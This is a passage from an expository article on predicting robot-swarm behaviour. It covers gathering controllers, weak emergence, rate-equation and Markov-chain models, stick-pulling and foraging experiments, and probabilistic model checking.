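The four numbers don't describe the arena, so they don't show whether there is a wall to follow. They also don't specify how far the sensor reaches. Gauci and colleagues proved that no controller of this kind can guarantee gathering if the sensor's range is limited. In simulations, they scattered 100 robots over a 10-meter by 10-meter square. Reducing the range to about 4.2 meters made almost no difference, but at 1.4 meters the robots typically ended up almost as scattered as they had started.

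The real e-pucks could reliably see only about 1.5 meters, yet they gathered, probably because their arena was much smaller. Each robot had less than a quarter of the floor space it had in the simulations, so other robots were more often within range. A person who knew the controller and the sensor's range, but not the size of the arena, could not have predicted whether the swarm would end up clustered or scattered.

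### Feedback between robots

Each robot responds to what it sees, and its movement changes what the others see. In the trials with real robots, small clusters formed quickly and then moved towards one another. Gauci and colleagues compare the process to convection. If a robot on the edge of one cluster cannot see another cluster, it often moves away and ends up at a point on the edge where it can. As this repeats, the whole cluster shifts towards the other one, although no robot is driving towards it.

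Even experts can misjudge this feedback. Aaron Becker, a robotics researcher, suggested that robots starting in a symmetrical ring would repeat the same movements forever without gathering. Daymude and colleagues simulated rings of three, five and ten robots, and the robots came together in every case. Small groups then kept touching and moving apart, while collisions broke the symmetry in larger groups.

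### Physical contact

In their proof, Daymude and colleagues arranged the robots in back-to-back pairs, with one group of three if the number was odd, so that every robot faced away from all the others. No robot sees another, so each tries to drive backwards and pushes against its partner. If the forces balance exactly, the robots stay there forever. Real e-pucks don't get stuck because slipping and uneven collisions let them push past each other. The controller specifies the wheel speeds in both cases, but whether the robots move depends on friction.

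But slipping doesn't always help. Steinberg and Solovey used the controller with −0.18 to simulate a ring of 6 to 11 robots facing outwards, with one more in the middle. The outer robots back into one another and block the way, while the middle robot always sees another robot and keeps turning on the spot. Making collisions bouncier in the simulation reduced the share of runs that ended in a single cluster. Steinberg and Solovey suspect that the ring closed faster and more evenly when the robots could slide. The change that solved the problem for two robots does not solve it for larger groups, and a reader would need a model of the collisions to predict how often those groups fail.

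### Outcomes that may require simulation

Philosophers have asked whether some collective outcomes can be predicted without running the system. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a state of a whole system weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the rules for the system's parts and the outside conditions. By this definition, even someone who knew everything about the system and could calculate extremely fast would have to simulate it step by step.

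Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off smaller moving patterns until it stabilizes at step 1,103. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the game from that pattern. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the grid will ever stabilize.

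This supports the doubters but does not prove that any particular swarm is unpredictable. Bedau knows of no proof that predicting the R pentomino's fate requires simulation, but he treats the claim as having good empirical support. When one moving e-puck meets a still one, the meeting is not weakly emergent, because the distance formula predicts it. Nobody has published such a formula for 40 moving robots, but one could exist. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites Wilson's objection that weak emergence describes only the limits of our knowledge, not a property of the system. Whether or not Wilson is right, an engineer without a formula has to simulate the swarm.

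Weakly emergent systems can also have simple laws at the level of the group. In the Game of Life, for example, someone can measure how often random starting patterns produce a certain moving shape and use the result as a law of probability. Gauci and colleagues similarly fitted a formula to their simulations of 100 to 1,000 robots:

average time to form one cluster = 5.34 × n^0.88 seconds

Here n is the number of robots. The formula gives about 5 minutes for 100 robots and 39 minutes for 1,000. Finding the formula took many simulations, but a person can use it to predict the time for 500 robots without running more. For some other swarms, researchers can derive equations for the group directly from a state machine.

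### Explaining a swarm by a leader or a story

People often explain collective patterns by assuming a leader or an intention. Brown and colleagues note that observers have attributed coordination in bird flocks to telepathy and in insects to a queen's control. The education researcher Mitchel Resnick called this habit the "centralized mindset". Someone watching the e-pucks might similarly conclude that a leader directs each cluster towards the next, or that the robots want to be together.

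Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, suggests why such mistakes persist. Chi distinguishes direct processes, such as the circulation of blood, from emergent ones, such as the spread of dye in water. Students can correct many misconceptions about direct processes fairly easily because their explanation, though mistaken, is of the right kind. Misconceptions about emergent processes are harder to correct because students treat these processes as direct. *Addressing robust misconceptions through the ontological distinction between sequential and emergent processes* connects this tendency with storytelling, which familiarizes people with explanations in which one event leads to the next.

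A state machine or behavior tree may lead engineers to mistake a swarm's behavior for a direct process, because it describes what one robot does next. But the research on misconceptions concerns students learning science, so it does not show how often engineers make this mistake.

### How a readable rule guides testing

Advocates of readable controllers can accept all this, as Jones and colleagues did when they wrote that understanding their tree does not make the swarm predictable. These advocates reply that a readable rule still reduces the number of plausible outcomes and shows what to test. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, used this idea to save computing time. Before simulating, they filtered out controllers whose robots would move very slowly, stay near their starting positions, or behave the same whether or not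 they saw another robot. The last check only compares the two rows in the controller's table. If the rows are the same, robots can affect one another only by bumping into each other.

The e-puck controller is better evidence for the advocates. Gauci and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of large swarms without seeing a failure. Daymude and colleagues later found the back-to-back deadlock by reasoning from the rule, and it applies to any controller that turns both wheels backwards, the right faster than the left, when no robot is ahead. Steinberg and Solovey found the shared circle the same way and could then suggest which number to change. A tester who had worked through the controller would know to start some robots back to back and others on the same circle, while random starting positions might never include either arrangement.

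This was possible partly because the controller has only two rows, so Steinberg and Solovey could sort all controllers of this form into 36 types and find a failure for each. A similar analysis of the kilobot tree would be much harder, because the tree has 18 nodes even after simplification and its robots also exchange messages. Predictions based on reading also need testing, since the back-to-back deadlock holds in theory but real e-pucks escape from it.

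## Calculating swarm behavior from a state machine

Researchers usually derive equations for a swarm by building a macroscopic model, which tracks how many robots are in each state instead of simulating every robot. The model's states and some of its parameters come from the controller, while the other parameters come from the arena and the size of the swarm.

### From states to equations

In this constructed example, robots wander around an arena of 4 square meters that contains a round resting site 50 cm across. They all run the same probabilistic state machine:

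- SEARCH: wander at 12 cm a second. On entering the site, go to REST.
- REST: stand still and count the robots resting at the site, including this one. Ten times a second, go to SEARCH with probability 0.05 / (1 + (R / 1.5)²), where R is the count.

Robots rest longer in groups. A robot resting alone leaves after about 3 seconds on average, while a robot resting in a group of 15 stays for more than 3 minutes.

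The model needs one variable for each state. If R of the N robots are resting, the other N − R must be searching, so a single equation is enough. Each transition then contributes one term:

dR/dt = a(N − R) − b·R / (1 + (R/K)²)

The left side is how fast the number of resting robots changes. The first term on the right is the number of robots that arrive each second, and the second is the number that leave. Two of the constants, K = 1.5 and b = 0.5 per second, come from the controller. The value of b follows from the robot making ten checks a second with a basic probability of 0.05.

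The encounter rate a comes from geometry. A robot finds the site if its path passes within 25 cm of the center, so it searches a strip 50 cm wide. At 12 cm a second, it covers 0.06 of the 4 square meters each second, so a is 0.015 per second. A searching robot therefore takes 67 seconds on average to find the site. A team could also measure a with one real robot.

The equation depends on three assumptions:

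- **The robots are well mixed.** A searching robot is equally likely to be anywhere in the arena. In reality, a robot that has just left the site is still next to it and may soon wander back in.
- **The robots have no long memory.** What a robot does next depends only on its current state and perhaps on how long it has been in that state.
- **There are many robots.** The equation treats R as a smooth average, so it can give an answer like 0.7 robots. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* justifies this with the law of large numbers, by which two large swarms of independent robots with the same controller behave almost identically.

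### The same controller with 10 and 20 robots

The number of resting robots is steady when arrivals equal departures. With 10 robots in the swarm, this happens only at 0.3 resting robots, so the site is usually empty. With 20, it happens at 0.7, 4.2 and 15.1 resting robots.

The middle value is a tipping point. When 3 of the 20 robots are resting, 0.255 arrive and 0.3 leave each second on average, so the resting group shrinks. When 5 are resting, 0.225 arrive and 0.206 leave, so it grows. The equation predicts that a swarm that starts with every robot searching will settle at 0.7 resting robots and stay there.

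Real arrivals are random, however, and a few robots may happen to reach the site before the others leave. A birth-death Markov chain includes this randomness. It treats R as a whole number that goes up by one when a robot arrives and down by one when a robot leaves, at the same rates as in the equation. In the long run, the swarm must go from R − 1 to R as often as it goes back, so the share of time P(R) that it spends with R robots resting is:

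P(R) = P(R − 1) × a(N − R + 1) / (b·R / (1 + (R/K)²))

A person can choose any starting value for P(0), work out the other values from it in a spreadsheet, and then scale all of them to add up to 1.

| Robots in the swarm | Steady numbers at rest | Share of time with five or more at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.7, 4.2 (unstable), 15.1 | 97% |

If all 20 robots start by searching, the chain takes about 70 seconds on average to reach five resting robots and about six minutes to reach 15. From 15, the number takes over an hour on average to fall below five. The rate equation gives the two stable values correctly but is wrong about where this swarm will spend most of its time.

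The controller is the same in every row of the table. A careful reader could tell from the formula in REST that the presence of other robots keeps a robot at the site, but not whether a large group will form. That also depends on N and a, which are not in the controller. Given those two numbers, the reader can calculate whether a large group will form without running a simulation, as long as the assumptions hold.

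### Pulling sticks together

The best-known test of this method is an experiment from the early 2000s. Small Khepera robots with grippers drove around a circular arena with a radius of 40 cm and had to pull four long sticks out of the ground. A single robot could lift a stick only halfway, so it held the stick there for a set time and let go if no other robot came. If a second robot arrived, it pulled the stick out completely, and the experimenter put the stick back in its hole.

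Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues, in *A Macroscopic Analytical Model of Collaboration in Distributed Robotic Systems*, reduced the controller to two states, searching and gripping. With S robots searching, G gripping and M sticks, their equation is:

dS/dt = −α·S·(M − G) + r·α·S·G + α·S′·(M − G′)·Γ

The first term counts robots that find a free stick and grip it. The second counts gripping robots that return to searching because a helper has arrived. The third counts robots that give up. S′ and G′ are the values of S and G one waiting time earlier, and Γ is the fraction of waiting robots that no other robot helped.

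The rate α again comes from geometry. A robot moves at 8 cm a second and detects sticks in a strip 14 cm wide, so it finds a given stick at a rate of 8 × 14 / 5,027, or about 0.02 per second. The factor r is 0.35 because a robot recognizes a stick held by another robot only if it approaches from the opposite side, within an arc of about 125 degrees. The researchers measured this angle with two real robots.

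The robots pull out r·α·S·G sticks per second. For a fixed number of robots, this product is largest when half are searching and half are gripping. The best waiting time τ is the one that produces this balance:

τ = 2 / (r·α·N) × ln[(1 − N/2M) / (1 − (1 + r)·N/2M)]

With four sticks, this gives about 16 seconds for two robots and 28 seconds for four. The formula has a solution only if there are fewer than 2 / (1 + r), or 1.48, robots per stick. Six robots with four sticks are just above that ratio. Above it, a longer wait never reduces the number of sticks pulled, so a robot can hold on indefinitely.

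By this equation, the critical ratio is one robot per stick only if r is 1, meaning that a held stick is as easy to recognize as a free one. If helping is harder, it can be better to give up after a while even when robots outnumber sticks and one is therefore always free to help.

### Where the predictions fail

In *Modeling Swarm Robotic Systems*, Martinoli, Easton and Agassounon tested a more detailed model with six states, including obstacle avoidance and a short "success dance" after each pull. They compared its predictions with those of a simulator that computes every robot's path and sensor readings. They also tested a microscopic model, which gives each robot its own copy of the state machine and decides each transition at random. With five robots, the microscopic model ran about 25,000 times faster than the simulator.

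| Experiment | Microscopic model | Macroscopic model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 robots, 4 sticks | Close to the simulator | Numerically wrong |
| 8 to 24 robots, 16 sticks, same density | Close to the simulator | Close to the simulator |
| 200 to 600 robots, same density | No simulator results for comparison | Differed from the microscopic model |
| More than 10 robots, 4 sticks | Too optimistic | Not part of this test |

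An example with four robots and four sticks shows why the two-state equation fails for small swarms. If the robots never give up, the equation predicts that about a quarter of them will always be searching. When three robots are each holding a stick, the fourth can either help one of them or take the last free stick, with odds of 3 × 0.35 to 1, or almost even. If it takes the last stick, no robot is left to help and all work stops permanently. The equation misses this because it tracks only the average number of searching robots, which stays above zero.

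Adding robots should make averages more reliable, so the disagreement at 200 to 600 robots is surprising. Martinoli and colleagues attribute it to how the robots affect one another. The average of a product like S × G is not generally the product of the averages, and the errors from treating them as equal can build up. Martinoli and colleagues did not calculate how large the error should be, so the good results with 8 to 24 robots do not guarantee accuracy for larger swarms.

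Crowding causes a different problem. The models calculate the probability of meeting an object by dividing the area in which a robot would detect it by the area of the arena. In the small arena, these detection areas take up 6.25 percent of the floor for each robot and 38 percent for the wall and sticks together, so for a robot with ten others around it, they add up to slightly more than the whole arena. In the simulator, crowded robots formed clusters, which left space around some sticks for others to work. The microscopic model could not represent these clusters and predicted that performance would keep improving with more robots.

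Martinoli and colleagues moved the sticks into four different arrangements in the simulator, and the models predicted the results as well as before. However, Lerman and colleagues warn that their equation poorly describes an arena where all the sticks are in one small area. Fitting numbers to the results also becomes harder to avoid when robots can see far or call one another from a particular direction.

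The comparison with real robots is weaker evidence, because the researchers ran each setting only three times. The real robots seemed to pull out slightly fewer sticks than the simulated ones. Martinoli and colleagues blame the grippers, which sometimes got entangled or dropped a stick when a noisy sensor falsely indicated that help had arrived.

### Foraging

For the foraging robots in our main example, the most important missing number is how much time they lose by getting in one another's way. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) derives a term for this from a foraging robot's state machine. When two searching robots meet, both have to stop searching to avoid a collision. When a searching robot meets one that is heading home or already avoiding someone, only one robot stops searching. With S of N robots searching, the number that stop searching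 each second is therefore proportional to:

S × (2S + (N − S)) = S × (S + N)

If both S and N double, this number quadruples.

Suppose that interference in a swarm of N robots leaves each robot a share 1 / (1 + 0.02(N − 1)) of its time for useful work. The 0.02 is invented, and a team would have to measure the real value. With this formula, 20 robots do the work of 14.5 undisturbed robots, and 40 do the work of 22.5, so doubling the swarm increases deliveries by 55 percent. The formula never predicts that adding robots will reduce deliveries, so it would mislead a team whose robots block the entrance to the nest.

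In *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, Liu, Winfield and Sa modeled robots that also learn from experience. Each item of food gives the swarm energy, but searching uses energy. Each robot therefore has one time limit for searching and another for resting in the nest. It adjusts both in response to its own successes, failures and collisions, and to the successes and failures of its teammates.

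This is difficult for a model that only counts robots, because each robot now has its own time limits. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by grouping robots that start resting at the same moment. The model gives each group a copy of the swarm's average resting time and adjusts that copy while the group rests. When the robots stop resting, the model merges the group's value back into the average, giving larger groups more weight. Liu and colleagues also combined the controller's nine states into five and added four for avoiding collisions.

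In simulations, this model reportedly predicted the swarm's energy with reasonable accuracy, both during a run and at its end. *Modeling and optimization of adaptive foraging in swarm robotic systems* (Liu and Winfield, 2010) reports very good accuracy in extensive simulations, then uses a genetic algorithm with the model to tune how strongly robots react to each kind of experience. Macroscopic models can therefore reduce the computation needed for automatic design as well as help people understand its results. The search may find settings that score well only because of a mistake in the equations, so the team should test the best settings in a full simulation.

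Equations can predict a swarm's behavior more accurately when they follow the controller more closely. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) compares two sets of equations for robots that choose between options by exchanging opinions. The basic set reproduced only the general pattern of the robot simulations. The second set also included the robots' alternation between exploring and broadcasting their opinions, and its numbers agreed closely with the simulations. This is good evidence that readable controllers are valuable, because a modeler has to know about such phases to include them.

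### Checking every possible run

A rate equation gives an average, but a safety assessor may want to know the probability of a rare event, which probabilistic model checking can provide. Software takes a Markov chain and a precise question, such as "How likely is it that five robots rest together within two minutes?", and calculates the answer from all possible runs. Konur, Dixon and Fisher argue in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* that simulations and experiments provide a less deep analysis, since each run tests only one course of events.

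The main obstacle is the number of combinations, about a million for 20 robots with two states each. But if the robots are identical, only the number in each state matters, which leaves 21 possibilities. With five states, counting the robots in each state reduces 95 trillion combinations to 10,626.

*Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2012) uses the PRISM model checker to analyze how effective a foraging swarm is. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) uses the same counting method for robots that find, pick up and drop off carriers in a cloakroom. Its model of the swarm has exactly the same states as the controller of one robot. The calculation is exact only for the model. If the model treats the robots as well mixed but they block one another at the cloakroom door, the software will give a precise result that doesn't describe the real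 swarm.

Verifying that a property holds for 20 robots also doesn't prove that it holds for 21. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, address this with a smaller, abstract model that represents swarms of every size. If a property holds in this model, it holds for any number of robots. They tested the method on the alpha algorithm, a program for robot swarms.

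Some properties appear only when the swarm is large enough. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a procedure for deciding whether a swarm has a given emergent property, and prove that it always gives a correct answer. They contrast this with earlier work, which tried to show that a system meets its requirements regardless of size. They instead look for a threshold, a number of robots from which the behavior appears.

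An engineer may need to know how likely a behavior is, which such a threshold doesn't show. In the resting example, five robots can rest together in any swarm of five or more, so the threshold for "possible" is five. But they do so 1 percent of the time in a swarm of 10 and 97 percent of the time in a swarm of 20. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano) shows that no procedure can answer every question about such probabilities when the number of robots is unknown, and provides a procedure that answers some of them.

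### Evolved trees, rule sets and networks

The engineers in these studies wrote the controllers by hand, with states that suited the analysis. Controllers from a search are often less convenient.

State machines built from modules, such as those of Chocolate, are the closest match. Some of their transitions become more likely as more robots gather nearby, which is the same kind of feedback as in the resting example. But behaviors like "move towards the light" concentrate the robots in one part of the arena, so a model that treats them as well mixed may miscalculate how often they meet. In Maple's trees, the currently running branch can serve as the state.

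For trees of any shape, the state has to include the running node and everything the tree has stored on its blackboard. The kilobot tree is harder still to model because its conditions depend on whether the robot is getting closer to the food or the nest, so the equations have to track where the robots are as well as how many are in each state. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* extends the method by replacing the number of robots in each state with their density at each point in space. The equations become much harder to solve, but they simplify if a robot's movement does not depend on its changes of state.

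The rule sets for the slope experiment look more manageable. A robot can be in one of four areas, make one of three movements, and carry an item or not, which gives 24 states. Four identical robots have 17,550 combinations of these states, not counting any evolved memory variables. The model would also need a variable for the number of items in the cache, like the one for free sticks in the stick-pulling model. With only four robots, a Markov chain would be better than a rate equation. The evolved mixtures of trees in BeTr-GEESE would be much harder to model, because each type of robot needs its own set of equations.

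Swarm behavior can still be calculated from a state machine that contains a neural network, if the network is confined to one state. In the stick-pulling robots, a small network controlled obstacle avoidance. Martinoli and colleagues did not need to analyze it. They measured how long avoidance took, which was about one second for an obstacle and two for another robot. They doubt that this would work for a controller consisting mainly of such routines, and suggest looking for attractors instead. Den Toom's evolved state machines show that having several states may not help either. If the robots spend 99 percent of their time in one state, a model that counts the robots in each state has almost nothing to predict.

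### Learning the model from data

A team that cannot read the controller can still estimate the rates by watching the robots. In the resting example, the team would record how many robots are resting and how often one leaves that state, then divide the number of departures by the total time robots spent resting. The observer only needs to recognize a resting robot, so the method works equally well for a neural network. *Towards Swarm Calculus* explains that a model covering only high-level features can apply to many swarms but loses the direct link to what each robot's program does.

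The drawback is clear when the team records 10 robots and wants to predict how 20 will behave. In an hour, groups of five or more resting robots exist for only about 42 seconds in total, and the team sees robots leave them about eight times. It almost never sees all 10 at rest, and it can't observe a group of 15. Yet the prediction for 20 robots depends on how rarely robots leave such large groups. The formula in REST gives the leaving probability for any group size, but a team without the controller has to guess how the trend continues or record a larger swarm.

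Training a controller can also include learning the numbers in a group equation. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) describes a swarm as a density that drifts, spreads out and changes through reactions, like a chemical in a moving liquid. A neural network learns to set the strength of each effect from what the robots sense nearby and a memory of earlier readings. Training penalizes the network when the robots' behavior does not fit the equation. A person cannot read the network itself, but can read the drift, spreading and reaction rates and relate them to the whole swarm's behavior.

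In this method, people choose the possible effects in advance and build the equation into the controller's training, so the method does not discover the equation for an existing controller. A good match between the equation and the controller is therefore partly a result of the design. The paper leaves finding the effects from data to future work. A harder test would be to take a network that another team had evolved only for its score, learn equations from runs with 10 robots, and predict the behavior of 20 robots.
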